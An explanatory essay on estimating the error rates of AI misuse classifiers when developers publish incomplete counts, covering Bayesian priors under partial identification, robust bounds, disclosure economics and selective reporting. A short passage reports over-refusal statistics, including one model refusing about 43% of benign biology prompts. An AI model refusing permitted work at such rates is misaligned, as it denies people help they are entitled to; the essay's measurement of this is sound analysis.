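A posterior can differ from its prior even when the parameter is unidentified, so comparing the two can mislead an analyst about which parts of an answer depend on the prior. *On Identification of Bayesian DSGE Models* (Koop, Pesaran and Smith, 2011) shows this for models of whole economies, where researchers often make this comparison. The same thing happens in the breast scan example. With uniform priors, the mean for the malignant total moves from 91 to about 117 only because the counts cut a different amount off each end of the range.

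Koop and colleagues suggest simulating larger and larger data sets to see how fast the posterior narrows. For an identified quantity, the variance shrinks in inverse proportion to the sample size. For an unidentified one, it shrinks more slowly or stops shrinking. If the breast study had included 100 times as many women, with the reported counts in the same proportions, the 95% interval for the scan's precision would narrow from about ±9 percentage points to about ±0.9. The interval for the share of women with a malignant lesion would still run from about 40% to 84%.

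According to Gustafson (2010), such a posterior covers exactly the identified set when data are unlimited, and its shape within that set comes from the part of the prior that the data can't change.

#### Credible intervals inside the identified set

*Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models* (Moon and Schorfheide, 2012) shows that, in large samples, the Bayesian interval of the most probable values leaves out part of the identified set, while a frequentist confidence interval for the same quantity extends slightly beyond the set at both ends.

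The million-exchange classifier has a flag rate of 0.05% and a known prevalence of 0.01%, so its FPR must lie between 0.0400% and 0.0500%. Even with unlimited traffic, a uniform prior on sensitivity spreads the posterior evenly over that range, giving a central 95% interval of 0.04025% to 0.04975%. If the classifier caught 99% of harmful exchanges, its true FPR would be 0.0401%, which is outside the interval.

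That interval excludes only the ends of the identified set, but a more informative prior gives a much narrower one. With a Beta(18, 2) prior on sensitivity, which has a mean of 90%, the 95% interval for the FPR is about 0.0401% to 0.0426%. This is a quarter as wide as the identified set, and the extra narrowness comes entirely from the prior. The result is valid in Bayesian terms, since 95% of such intervals would contain the true FPR if sensitivities were distributed as the prior assumes. But a reader can't take a narrow interval as a sign of a large or careful study.

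### Reporting the answer under every prior

Giacomini and Kitagawa (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, propose a Bayesian method that does not require the analyst to choose the part of the prior that the data cannot revise. The analyst chooses one prior as usual for the part that the data can revise, which here covers the flag rate and the precision. The other part describes how the unflagged items divide between misses and true negatives. For this part, they allow every possible prior and calculate the whole class of resulting posteriors.

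An analyst can then report the lowest and highest probabilities that posteriors in the class give to a statement. The lowest is the probability that the statement is true everywhere in the identified set, and the highest is the probability that it is true somewhere in the set.

Suppose a company reports only that its classifier flagged 500 of a million exchanges, and that it flags harmful exchanges at least as often as harmless ones. The FPR then lies between zero and the true flag rate, which the reported 0.05% estimates with little sampling error. Under every prior, there is at least a 98% probability that the FPR is below 0.055%. But the probability that most flags are correct can be anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on the prior, because the report contains no information about whether they are.

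Giacomini and Kitagawa also define a robust credible region, an interval that has at least the stated probability whichever prior the analyst picks. They use it to measure how much of an answer's apparent precision comes from the prior:

share due to the prior = 1 − (width of the ordinary credible interval) / (width of the robust one)

For the malignant total in the breast study, the robust interval is the whole range from 71 to 154, a width of 83. The joint model's interval is 22 wide, so its priors narrowed the range by 73%. Uniform priors give an interval 80 wide, so they narrowed it by only 4%. A paper could print this percentage next to its interval with almost no extra work.

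When Giacomini and Kitagawa reanalysed a standard model of monetary policy, all the 90% robust regions they reported included zero. Restrictions on the signs of the effects had little power by themselves, so the usual Bayesian results from them depended largely on the part of the prior that the data cannot revise. Adding stronger restrictions made the choice of prior matter less. *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions* (2026) notes that robust methods have exposed the same problem in several other applications.

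A related approach drops the second part of the prior. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) puts a prior only on what the data can identify and treats the identified set as the unknown. The posterior converges on the true set as data accumulate, but it assigns no probabilities to values within the set.

### Bounds or weights

Neither side of this debate thinks the data can choose among values in the identified set. They disagree about whether an analyst should.

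The best argument for publishing only bounds is that readers can't easily see the assumptions behind a single posterior. An interval of 71 to 93 looks like a measurement unless the reader notices the Beta(1, 0.1) prior and knows that it nearly rules out misses. More data also could not settle a dispute between two analysts with different priors. Giacomini and Kitagawa connect their lower and upper probabilities to what Manski calls a "domain of consensus", the conclusions that people can share whatever they assume about what the data leave open. This matters a good deal for safety claims, because the company that picks the prior often benefits from a flattering answer.

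Defenders of Bayesian estimates can reply that bounds contain prior beliefs too, and rather crude ones. A ceiling of 1% on the prevalence of misuse, for instance, treats 1% as possible and 1.01% as impossible. In *Advances in Using Vector Autoregressions to Estimate Structural Magnitudes*, Baumeister and Hamilton describe the traditional restrictions in economic models as a claim to have exact prior information, and say Bayesian inference lets researchers admit that the information is imperfect. In an earlier paper, *Sign Restrictions, Structural Vector Autoregressions, and Useful Prior Information* (2015), they accept that a prior's influence doesn't vanish with more data, and conclude that researchers should openly acknowledge and defend their priors.

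The case for using weights is stronger when there is a decision to make. Suppose the company in the million-exchange example could add a second check that would catch all the remaining misses, but it considers adding the check as bad as 100 misses. If it knows only that at most 10,000 exchanges are harmful, there could be anywhere from 0 to 9,910 misses, so it can't decide from the bounds alone. Someone with good reason to believe that the classifier catches about 90% of misuse would expect around ten misses and turn the check down.

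The company can decide without weights, but only by planning for the worst. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) describes the rule that results from allowing every prior, which is to choose the action with the smallest average worst-case loss. Under this rule, the company would buy the second check even if it cost as much as 9,000 misses. That may be reasonable for a classifier that screens for biological weapons, but it would be absurd for a spam filter.

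#### Does the shape of the posterior help?

In *Bayesian Inference in Partially Identified Models*, Gustafson (2011) tested whether it is useful to weight some values in the identified set more than others. The two examples were a medical trial in which some patients ignore their assigned treatment, and the joint effect of a gene and an exposure on a disease, with no data on who had been exposed. Gustafson drew thousands of true values from a prior, assumed unlimited data, and compared the posterior density at the true value with the densities two cruder distributions gave it. One was flat across the identified set, and the other was the prior for the quantity of interest, cut off at the set's ends.

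The full posterior was typically 10% to 15% higher at the true value. Almost all of this advantage came from using the prior properly. Information in the data beyond the two ends of the range added about 2.4% in the first example and 0.3% in the second.

Gustafson drew the true values from the same prior that the analyst used, which is the most favourable case, and therefore also tested the trial example with a mismatched prior. In that test, nearly all patients followed their assignment, although the analyst's prior treated all mixtures as equally likely. The posterior still did better than the flat distribution. This is encouraging, but it is only one kind of mismatch in one example, and an advantage of 10% to 15% is modest compared with the harm a badly wrong prior can do.

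*Estimation under Ambiguity* (Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig, 2019) proposes a compromise between using one prior and using all priors, because either can misrepresent what a researcher knows. The analyst can start from a probabilistic belief about the unidentified part and still use a set of priors. For a safety classifier, that set might contain every prior that puts the average sensitivity between 60% and 95%.

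Published safety results should probably give the bounds first, because readers have no reason to share the developer's prior. A posterior can follow, with its prior stated beside it. Giacomini and Kitagawa suggest that researchers could report both kinds of result. When a company has to set a threshold quickly, its staff will weigh the possibilities anyway, and it is better that they do so explicitly.

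### Borrowing a prior from other classifiers

A prior is easiest to defend when it comes from data on comparable tests. Researchers who combine studies of a medical test do this with a hierarchical model. Each study has its own sensitivity, and the model treats these sensitivities as draws from a common distribution, usually a bell curve on the log-odds scale:

log(sensitivity / (1 − sensitivity)) ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

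Here μ is the typical value and τ is the spread between studies. The FPR has a similar curve, and the model includes a correlation between sensitivity and FPR because both tend to rise as the threshold falls. Studies with full tables provide the estimates of μ and τ. The fitted curve then predicts the sensitivity of another test from the same family, and this prediction can serve as the prior if that test's table is incomplete.

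The value of the borrowed information depends mostly on τ. Suppose the typical sensitivity is 90% and a new classifier has 90 true positives.

| Spread between classifiers (τ) | 95% range for the new sensitivity | Implied misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 83% to 94% | 6 to 18 |
| 1.5 | 32% to 99% | 1 to 189 |

τ is hard to estimate from a few tables. With five, its true value could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, even if each table's sensitivity were known exactly. The analyst therefore also needs a prior for τ, and with so few tables that prior will affect the answer.

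#### Are the classifiers similar enough?

Pooling assumes that the tests are exchangeable, meaning that the analyst has no reason in advance to expect a higher rate from one than from another. Hospitals that use the same scanner on similar patients roughly meet this assumption. AI developers meet it less well because they choose different thresholds, forbid different things and count different units. For example, a company that deliberately blocks a wide margin of harmless requests will have a high FPR.

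Refusal rates on SecureBio's benign biology prompts vary widely between models. GPT-5.6 Sol refused about 1%, GPT-6 Astra refused 4.7%, and one Anthropic model refused about 43% in November 2026. A normal distribution fitted to the log-odds of these three rates gives a 95% range for the next model of 0.1% to 84%, which is too wide to be much use as a prior.

Systems from one developer can be much more alike. The four Anthropic filters that Cunningham and colleagues compared refused between 0.036% and 0.073% of production queries, and the same calculation gives a range of 0.025% to 0.089% for a fifth. Both calculated ranges ignore the uncertainty in the fitted curve, which would widen them. The four filters are similar partly because they were tuned to a common refusal rate, and earlier Anthropic filters refused far more traffic. The range for a fifth filter therefore applies only if it also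 has a similar design and target refusal rate.

An analyst could add known differences to the model, such as the subject a filter covers or the test set behind each figure. But estimating the effect of each one requires more full tables, which the field lacks.

#### Are the full tables a fair sample?

Pooling methods generally need each study's full cross-tabulation, so studies that report only part of it are left out. This may distort the pool of studies even in medicine, where the STARD reporting guidelines for diagnostic test studies recommend printing the full cross-tabulation. Antonijevic and colleagues cite a recent audit which found that compliance remains uneven.

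Developers of misuse classifiers decide which figures to publish, and they may well publish the good ones. Suppose sensitivities are spread evenly between 50% and 100%, and developers publish only those above 80%. The published sensitivities then average 90%, and the unpublished ones average 65%. An analyst needs a borrowed prior only for the unpublished ones, so a prior pooled from the published figures would be too high in the cases where it is used. It would also be too narrow, because the published sensitivities would have less than half the spread of the full set.

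Pooling is therefore easiest to defend for successive versions of one classifier, tested on the same items, when the developer publishes every version's results. Pooling across companies can help identify plausible values, but it can't yet provide a prior that a sceptical reader would have to accept.

### Rerunning the analysis with three priors

An analyst can find out how much the prior matters, whatever its source, by rerunning the model with other priors. Three are enough for a first check: a flat prior, one a defender of the classifier would choose, and one a critic would choose. The last two should be beliefs an informed person could hold, and the analyst should commit to all three before seeing any results.

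The table below compares three runs of the million-exchange example that differ only in the prior for sensitivity. The report gives 90 true positives, 410 false positives and the total number of exchanges. All three runs use a uniform prior on the FPR and treat every number of harmful exchanges up to 10,000 as equally likely.

| Prior for sensitivity | FPR, 95% interval | Sensitivity, median (95% interval) | Misses, median |
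|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.037% to 0.045% | 10% (1% to 89%) | about 860 |
| Defender: Beta(18, 2), mean 90% | 0.037% to 0.045% | 91% (73% to 99%) | about 9 |
| Critic: Beta(2, 18), mean 10% | 0.037% to 0.045% | 5% (1% to 19%) | about 1,900 |

The interval for the FPR is the same to three decimals in every row. Its width comes from sampling error, which more traffic would reduce. The defender's and the critic's intervals for sensitivity, however, do not overlap. In the example, the defender is right because the classifier catches 90 of 100 harmful exchanges. If it had caught 90 of 1,900, the report would have contained the same number of true positives and nearly the same number of false positives, but the critic would have been right.

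The flat prior can't be used to decide between them, because its median of 10% depends on the ceiling of 10,000 harmful exchanges. Lowering that ceiling to 1,000 raises the median to 30% but barely changes the FPR.

Even if three priors give similar answers, a fourth might not. *Robust Bayesian Analysis for Econometrics* (Giacomini, Kitagawa and Read, 2021) reviews methods that search a whole set of priors for the most extreme results. This example doesn't need such a search, because the algebraic bounds hold under any prior that keeps prevalence at or below 1%. The bounds are narrow for the FPR and very wide for sensitivity, so an analyst could publish the FPR as a finding but should report any sensitivity estimate with the prior that produced it.

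## What a developer's silence tells the reader

The Bayesian models so far estimate a missing figure from a prior and the reported counts, and they assume it is missing by chance. But a company chooses what to publish, and it may leave out a false-positive rate because it is high. In that case the omission is evidence about the missing figure, and a model that ignores it will underestimate the rate.

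### When a reader can ignore the reason for an omission

*Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976) gives two conditions under which a Bayesian analyst can ignore the process that causes missing data. The data must be "missing at random", which means that, given the observed data, the chance of an omission doesn't depend on the missing value. The parameter that governs omissions must also be "distinct" from the one the analyst wants to estimate, so that learning about one reveals nothing about the other. These are the weakest general conditions under which ignoring the process always leads to correct inferences.

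In the simplest case, every developer is equally likely to leave out its false positive rate (FPR). A textbook section, *1.2 Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, calls this "missing completely at random". Rubin's looser condition lets the chance of omission vary with things the reader can see, such as company size, as long as it doesn't also depend on the unpublished FPR. Suppose large companies publish their FPR 70% of the time and small ones 20%, whatever the FPR is. A reader who can see that a company is small should start from a prior for small companies, and then learns nothing more about the company's FPR from its silence.

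The requirement that the parameters be distinct is easy to overlook, but when it fails, silence can be a sign of a high FPR even if no developer is hiding anything. Suppose half of all developers are careful. Careful developers publish 80% of the time, and 80% of them have a low FPR. For careless developers, both figures are 20%. Every developer decides whether to publish before it measures anything, so the result can't influence the decision. Even so, four out of five silent developers are careless, and 68% of silent developers have a high FPR, compared with 50% of all developers.

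### A model in which the rate affects its own publication

To allow for selective reporting, an analyst adds one factor to Bayes' theorem:

posterior for the FPR ∝ prior × likelihood of the reported figures × (1 − r(FPR))

Here r(FPR) is the chance that a developer with that FPR would publish it, so 1 − r is the chance that the developer stays silent. If r is the same for every FPR, the last factor is a constant and drops out, which gives the models used so far.

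Suppose a classifier's false positive rate (FPR) is either 1% or 10%, with equal probability. Developers with the low rate publish it 60% of the time, and developers with the high rate publish it 10% of the time. Out of 200 developers, 100 with each rate, 60 would publish a low rate and 10 would publish a high one. The other 130 would publish nothing, and 90 of them would have the high rate. Silence therefore raises the probability of the high rate from 50% to 69%, and the expected FPR from 5.5% to 7.2%.

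The result depends entirely on the two reporting chances.

| Developers with a 1% FPR publish it | Developers with a 10% FPR publish it | Probability of the 10% FPR after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 50% |
| 6% | 1% | 51% |
| 60% | 10% | 69% |
| 90% | 10% | 90% |
| 99% | 1% | 99% |
| 10% | 60% | 31% |

In the second row, developers with the low rate are six times as likely to publish, just as in the main example, but a reader learns almost nothing from silence because hardly anyone publishes. The inference depends on the ratio between the two groups' chances of staying silent, which here is only 99 to 94. A missing FPR becomes strong evidence of a high rate once most good classifiers come with a published one.

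In the last row, developers with the high rate are more likely to publish, which is the reverse of the usual suspicion. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford course slides on what companies tell investors, points out that managers often disclose bad news, perhaps because they want a reputation for openness or fear a lawsuit if they keep quiet. AI developers sometimes do it too. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra shows that the model over-refuses twice as often as its predecessor, a comparison that a company interested only in flattering figures would have left out.

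Neither a single report nor a survey of the whole industry can show how likely developers with low and high error rates are to publish them. If a reader counts 60 developers that published low rates, 10 that published high rates and 130 that published nothing, many explanations fit. If all the silent developers have low rates, then 32% of low-rate developers publish and every high-rate developer does. If they all have high rates, then every low-rate developer publishes and only 7% of high-rate ones do. Finding out which is closer to the truth requires testing the silent developers' systems, as SecureBio does.

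A reader who doesn't want to guess the reporting chances can still put a lower bound on the probability of the high rate. If developers with the high rate are no more likely to publish than developers with the low rate, silence can't reduce that probability. In the example, it is then somewhere between 50% and 100%.

### The argument for assuming the worst

Arguments that two economists published in 1981 imply that a reader should assume the highest error rate consistent with what a developer reports. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller whose boxes hold up to 100 apples. The seller can't lie about the contents but can be vague. A buyer who sees no label should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have written "at least three". By the same reasoning, a buyer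 who reads "at least six" should conclude that the box holds exactly six.

The argument, known as unravelling, also applies to error rates. Suppose developers' FPRs are spread evenly between 0% and 10%, and only those below 1% publish. The silent developers then average 5.5%, so one with an FPR of 3% looks worse than it is and would benefit from publishing. Once everyone below 5.5% has published, the silent average rises to 7.75%, so those below 7.75% have reason to publish too. This continues until only developers with an FPR of 10% have nothing to gain by publishing. Smith applies the same reasoning to students deciding whether to reveal their grades.

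Milgrom proved the result in *Good News and Bad News* (1981) without reasoning round by round. His proof concerns a salesman who can conceal facts but not misstate them, and the same argument applies to developers. A developer can always publish its exact rate, so in equilibrium it never looks worse than it is. Readers who draw correct inferences are right on average, so developers as a group don't look better than they are. Both statements can be true only if each developer looks exactly as good as it is, so none manages to conceal anything. Grossman reached the same conclusion for a single seller with no competitors or repeat customers, who should be the most tempted to mislead.

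The worst case for a partial report is the unfavourable end of the identified set. The flag rate caps the FPR, so a fully sceptical reader who sees only a flag rate of 0.05% would assume that the FPR is 0.05% and the precision is zero. If the developer publishes only a sensitivity, the same reader would have to assume an FPR of 100%, which is clearly wrong for a chatbot that millions of people use without being blocked.

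The argument also implies that all but the worst developers will publish everything, but none of the main reports from Anthropic and OpenAI gives a classifier's precision on real traffic. Their classifiers can't all have the worst possible precision, so at least one of the argument's premises must be false. Those premises are that readers can verify what developers publish, that publishing has no downside for the developer, that readers know the developer has the figure, and that readers are sceptical when the figure is missing.

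#### Figures that outsiders can't check

Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight, which anyone can check easily, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. An FPR from a company's own traffic falls between the two. It is a precise number, but outsiders don't have the traffic or the labels, and the company decides what counts as a false positive. Anthropic's definition for Fable 5.1, for example, leaves out harmless requests that it blocks on purpose. Readers who can't check a good figure will discount it, so a developer with a good classifier gains less by publishing. Its silence is therefore less suspicious.

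A false positive rate on a public set of prompts is much easier to verify, because anyone with access to the product can repeat the test. A developer that declines to publish even that rate can't say it withheld the figure because it would be hard to check.

Grossman also considers products whose quality nobody can verify. A car maker can't easily prove that a car is well built, but it can offer a guarantee against breakdowns, and buyers should be suspicious if the guarantee is incomplete. An AI company could give customers a refund whenever an independent reviewer decides that the classifier blocked them by mistake. The higher the company's FPR, the more these refunds would cost it. Refunds wouldn't work as a guarantee of sensitivity, because a person who got help with a weapon wouldn't report the classifier's mistake.

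#### The cost of publishing

If publishing has a cost, developers with mediocre figures will not publish them. Smith presents a model of this kind, which goes back to Jovanovic and Verrecchia in the early 1980s. In the model, a firm discloses only if its gain from disclosure exceeds the cost, and at the threshold the two are equal.

Suppose FPRs are spread evenly between 0% and 10%, and a developer dislikes publishing as much as it would dislike readers thinking its FPR was one percentage point higher. Developers with FPRs below 8% then publish, and the silent ones average 9%. If the dislike is equivalent to three points, only those below 4% publish, and the silent ones average 7%. At five points or more, nobody publishes, so readers learn nothing from a developer's silence.

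A developer might plausibly give privacy and security as reasons for not reporting an error rate. Privacy is a poor reason to withhold a false positive rate that the developer has already calculated, because a rate based on a million conversations identifies nobody. It is a better reason not to calculate one, because somebody has to read users' conversations to decide which flags were wrong. If a business customer's contract stops the developer from keeping conversations, reviewers may have none to read.

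Security is a stronger reason for withholding some figures than others. If a company reported that its classifier catches 95% of harmful requests in English but 60% in another language, attackers would know which language to use. They would learn very little from an overall false positive rate. They might infer how strict the threshold is, but they could learn more by sending requests and seeing which ones the classifier blocks.

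Publishing a sensitivity of 60% encourages attackers more than publishing 99%, so a company has a stronger security reason to withhold the figure when its classifier is weak. A reader should therefore lower their estimate of a withheld sensitivity even if they believe the company withheld it purely to protect the public.

#### Developers that may have no figure

Milgrom noted that the buyer in the unravelling argument must be able to verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know", and suggested studying cases where it is uncertain how much the seller knows. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, took up the related question of why managers withhold information whose release wouldn't affect their firm's future earnings. In the explanation later researchers have used most, investors can't tell a manager who has bad news from one who has no news, and a manager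 with no news can't prove it.

Suppose a share p of developers have never measured their FPR, and that this has nothing to do with how high it is. Those developers have an average FPR, so a developer with a bad figure can benefit from being mistaken for one of them. In equilibrium, a developer with a figure publishes if its FPR is below a threshold t, which equals the average FPR of everyone who stays silent:

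t = (p × μ + (1 − p) × P(FPR > t) × E(FPR | FPR > t)) / (p + (1 − p) × P(FPR > t))

Here μ is the average FPR of all developers, and the last term in the numerator is the average FPR of those above the threshold. When FPRs are spread evenly between 0% and 10%, the solution is t = 10% / (1 + √p).

| Developers with no figure | Developers that stay silent | Silent developers that are hiding a figure | FPR that silence implies |
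|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 90% | 9.1% |
| 10% | 32% | 68% | 7.6% |
| 25% | 50% | 50% | 6.7% |
| 50% | 71% | 29% | 5.9% |
| 90% | 95% | 5% | 5.1% |

Even if only one developer in a hundred has no figure, ten in a hundred stay silent, because nine withhold their figure knowing that readers can't tell whether they have one. The FPR above which developers withhold their figure never falls below the average of 5%, so developers that are better than average always publish if they have a figure. When most developers have no figure, silence implies an FPR only slightly worse than average.

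Which row to use depends on which figure is missing. A company that runs a classifier on real traffic almost certainly knows the flag rate, because it can count the flags. Anthropic's researchers tuned their thresholds on public conversations, so they had something close to an FPR on ordinary test data before they published. To get an FPR on real traffic, a company has to review a sample of its flags, which is a small job for a large developer. Sensitivity on real traffic is much harder to measure, and the company may well never have tried. Silence about the FPR is therefore more suspicious than silence about sensitivity on real traffic.

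Smith makes a similar distinction about companies in general. In many settings managers clearly have the information, so when they withhold it, the more likely reason is the cost of disclosure. Dye's model fits better when information arrives at times outsiders can't predict, as with clinical trial results.

A developer that expects an embarrassing FPR may also choose not to calculate it, and can then truthfully say that it has no figure. *Why managers with low forecast precision select high disclosure intensity* (Gietzmann and Ostaszewski, 2012) extends Dye's model so that managers choose how likely they are to learn their firm's value. In this model, the managers with the least precise forecasts disclose most often, but disclosure only partly makes up for the uncertainty, and their firms still face the highest cost of capital. If AI companies behave in the same way, a long system card may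 be an attempt to reassure doubtful readers rather than a sign of better classifiers.

#### Readers who trust silence too much

Unravelling also requires readers to draw the right conclusion when information is missing. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested whether people do this in a simple laboratory game. One player had private information and chose whether to disclose it to another, who had to act with or without it. Informed players disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, as the theory predicts when the reader isn't fully sceptical.

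The players who received information were often not sceptical enough about what they hadn't been shown, at least when they didn't get repeated feedback on their decisions. The senders took advantage of this. How much they withheld was strongly related to how they expected the receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average.

The unravelling stops if readers trust silent developers even a little too much. Suppose FPRs are spread evenly between 0% and 10%, and readers assume a silent developer has the average FPR of 5%. Every developer above 5% then stays silent, and the true average among them is 7.5%. If readers are partly sceptical, and their estimate is halfway between 5% and the silent developers' true average, developers above about 6.7% still stay silent. Readers then estimate the silent developers' average FPR at about 6.7%, when it is actually about 8.3%.

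The finding about feedback matters for safety classifiers because users get plenty of feedback on false positives and almost none on misses. A programmer whose harmless requests keep getting blocked soon learns that the FPR is higher than they had hoped when the company didn't report it. But users aren't told when a classifier lets a dangerous answer through to somebody else. Readers may therefore learn to be suspicious of a missing FPR, but they have little chance to learn the same about a missing sensitivity.

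A laboratory game is very different from a safety report. Professional evaluators and journalists read system cards too, and they probably notice gaps that most customers miss. One attentive reader can also warn the others, which the players in a two-person game couldn't do.

### How much innocent reasons weaken the evidence

Some developers will stay silent for reasons unrelated to their FPR. A small company may not have the staff to review flags, or its lawyers may prohibit publishing any operating data. An analyst can add these developers to the two-rate example by assuming that a certain share of developers can't publish, whatever their rates, and that the rest still publish 60% of low rates and 10% of high ones.

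| Developers with an unrelated reason for silence | Probability of the 10% FPR after silence |
|---|---|
| 0% | 69% |
| 50% | 58% |
| 80% | 53% |

If half of all developers have a reason for silence unrelated to their results, silence should shift the reader's estimate less than half as much as it otherwise would. That assumption is probably closer to the truth for sensitivity on real traffic, which few companies can measure well, than for the false positive rate on a public test set.

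The figures a developer does publish can help a reader judge why it withheld others. If it publishes a flag rate from its own traffic, a blanket rule against releasing operating data can't explain a missing precision. A developer worried about helping attackers would probably withhold its sensitivity and publish its FPR. OpenAI's card for o3 does the opposite for its biological-risk monitor, giving a catch rate but no FPR, so a fear of helping attackers is not a convincing explanation for the omission. That doesn't prove the FPR was bad. OpenAI may have considered the catch rate more relevant to catastrophic risk, or it may not have measured the FPR in a form it was willing to publish.

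### Choosing among thresholds, test sets and versions

A developer that publishes all four cells can still be selective, because it usually has many tables to choose from. Each threshold, test set and version of the classifier gives a different one. Milgrom analysed a seller who has N pieces of evidence for a buyer who can take in only k of them. In one equilibrium, the seller always presents the k most favourable pieces, and the buyer, knowing this, assumes the rest are no better than the worst one presented. If a system card reports FPRs of 1%, 1.5% and 2% on three test sets, a reader following Milgrom's buyer would assume an FPR of at least 2% on any test set that the developer used but did not report.

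#### Selective cutoffs in depression screening

Medical researchers have measured this kind of selection with the PHQ-9, a nine-question form that screens for depression. A patient whose score reaches a cutoff, usually 10, counts as positive. One team obtained the individual patient data behind 13 of 16 published studies, so it could calculate the form's accuracy at every cutoff and compare the results with those published. Eleven of the 13 studies had reported results for the standard cutoff, but no more than six had done so for any other relevant cutoff.

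The missing results were not a random selection. If the form missed many depressed patients at the standard cutoff, researchers tended to report lower cutoffs, which catch more people. If it caught nearly all of them, they more often reported higher ones. Pooling only the published results therefore made sensitivity appear to rise over part of the range as the cutoff became stricter, which is impossible because a stricter cutoff cannot flag more people. The pooled sensitivity was off by 5% to 15% at cutoffs other than 10, while specificity was within 1% at every cutoff.

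Choosing the best cutoff misleads readers even when the researchers don't intend it to. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, combined 100 studies with 44,503 participants and treated them as a full population in which the questionnaire's true accuracy was known. They drew 1,000 random samples at each of four sizes, from 100 to 1,000 people. In each sample they picked the cutoff with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, as most researchers in the field do, and measured its accuracy on the same people.

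The chosen cutoffs often differed from the best one for the whole population, and the form looked more accurate than it was. Sensitivity was overstated, though less so in larger samples, while specificity was off by no more than one percentage point. Levis and colleagues describe an earlier study that did the same with a questionnaire for postnatal depression. In samples of 100 people, the "best" cutoff ranged from 5 to 17, and sensitivity came out 7 points too high on average. In samples of 1,000, the cutoff ranged from 8 to 13, and sensitivity was 1 point too high on average.

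Sensitivity is the less reliable figure in these studies because few participants are depressed. Levis and colleagues cite a review of 172 studies in which the median study had 194 participants and about 20 cases of depression. A developer that tunes a threshold on a few successful attacks and reports the catch rate on those attacks would have the same problem. It can avoid this by fixing the threshold on one dataset and measuring on another, as Cunningham and colleagues did for refusals.

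A reader should also check that the two error rates come from the same threshold and the same version of the classifier. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of harmful requests with a false positive rate of 2% at one threshold, and 80% with a false positive rate of 0.1% at a stricter one. A report that paired the 95% with the 0.1% would be misleading even though both figures are correct, because the classifier doesn't achieve both at the same threshold. Mixing versions causes the same problem. For example, a catch rate measured on Sharma and colleagues' prototype can't be paired with the much lower refusal rate of their improved filter.

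#### Private versions on an AI leaderboard

The best evidence that AI developers select among versions concerns general ability, not safety. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that a handful of companies could privately test several versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a widely used leaderboard for AI models, and retract scores they didn't like, which biased the published scores upwards. In the most extreme case, Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

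This shows that some developers were willing to run many tests and publish the best result when the rules let them. It doesn't show that anyone has selected safety figures in the same way. Companies compete openly for leaderboard places, while a false positive rate in a system card attracts much less attention.

Reporting only the version with the lowest false positive rate (FPR) could make a classifier look much better than it is, even if all the versions were equally good. Suppose a developer builds 27 versions of a classifier, each with a true FPR of 1%, and tests each one on a fresh set of 1,000 harmless prompts. A typical version would flag about ten prompts. The version with the fewest flags would flag about four on average, so the developer could truthfully report an FPR of 0.4%. A reader who thought the developer had tested only one version would take that as good evidence that the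 true rate was below 1%, since a classifier with a 1% FPR flags four or fewer of 1,000 prompts only about 3% of the time. With 27 versions, the chance that at least one does so is about 54%.

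## Doubtful labels, unreviewed traffic and shifting denominators

Even if a developer publishes all four counts from a single test, the rates calculated from them can be badly wrong. Some reference labels may be wrong, or reviewers may have checked only what the classifier flagged. The counts may also leave out requests on which the classifier returned no verdict, or come from a test set that doesn't resemble real traffic.

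### When the reference standard makes mistakes

Researchers usually treat the reference standard as correct. If it isn't, they measure only "apparent" sensitivity, the share of items labelled harmful that the classifier flags. When harm is rare, apparent sensitivity can be very different from true sensitivity.

Suppose reviewers label all the exchanges in the million-exchange example. They recognise all 100 harmful ones but wrongly label 0.1% of the harmless ones as harmful, which adds about 1,000 exchanges to the "harmful" column. If the label errors are independent of the flags, the classifier flags 0.041% of those 1,000, or less than one on average.

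| | Labelled harmful | Labelled harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 410 |
| Not flagged | 1,010 | 998,490 |

The apparent recall is 90/1,100, or about 8%, although the classifier really catches 90% of harmful exchanges. The precision and the FPR hardly change.

The opposite label error distorts the estimates much less. If reviewers miss 10% of the harmful exchanges, again regardless of whether the classifier flagged them, the apparent recall stays at 90% and the apparent precision falls only from 18% to 16%.

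#### Bounds on the true error rates

Obradović (2023), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, derived bounds that don't assume independent errors. The analyst needs to know the reference's own sensitivity and specificity, at least roughly. These give the true prevalence:

prevalence = (share labelled harmful + reference specificity − 1) / (reference sensitivity + reference specificity − 1)

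The prevalence determines how many items the reference mislabelled in each direction, but not how many of those the classifier flagged. The method therefore calculates the most and the fewest the classifier could have flagged, which gives the highest and lowest possible sensitivity. These bounds are sharp, meaning that no narrower range is possible without further assumptions. Because the total number of flags is fixed, each additional true positive means one fewer false positive, so sensitivity and specificity rise and fall together.

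Obradović applied the method to BinaxNOW, a rapid Covid test that researchers had compared with laboratory PCR tests. Following earlier studies, Obradović assumed that PCR gives no false positives but misses 10% of infections. In the study behind the test's emergency authorisation, PCR found 117 infections among 460 people with symptoms, so about 130 people must have been infected. BinaxNOW detected 99 of the 117. It also gave positive results for five people who tested negative by PCR, and any number of these five could be among the 13 infections that PCR missed. BinaxNOW therefore detected 99 to 104 of 130 infections, which gives a false-negative rate of 20% to 24%, compared with an apparent rate of 15.4%.

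In data from an independent study at a community testing site, the upper bound on the false-negative rate was 26.3% for people with symptoms and 38.1% for people without. Obradović reports that these are 3.17 and 4.59 times the "apparent" false-negative rate, but that rate is 8.3%, an often-cited interim figure from the authorisation study. The apparent rates in the same two groups were 18.1% and 31.2%, so the upper bounds are only about 1.5 and 1.2 times as high. Most of the reported difference therefore comes from comparing different groups of people, and less of it from PCR errors.

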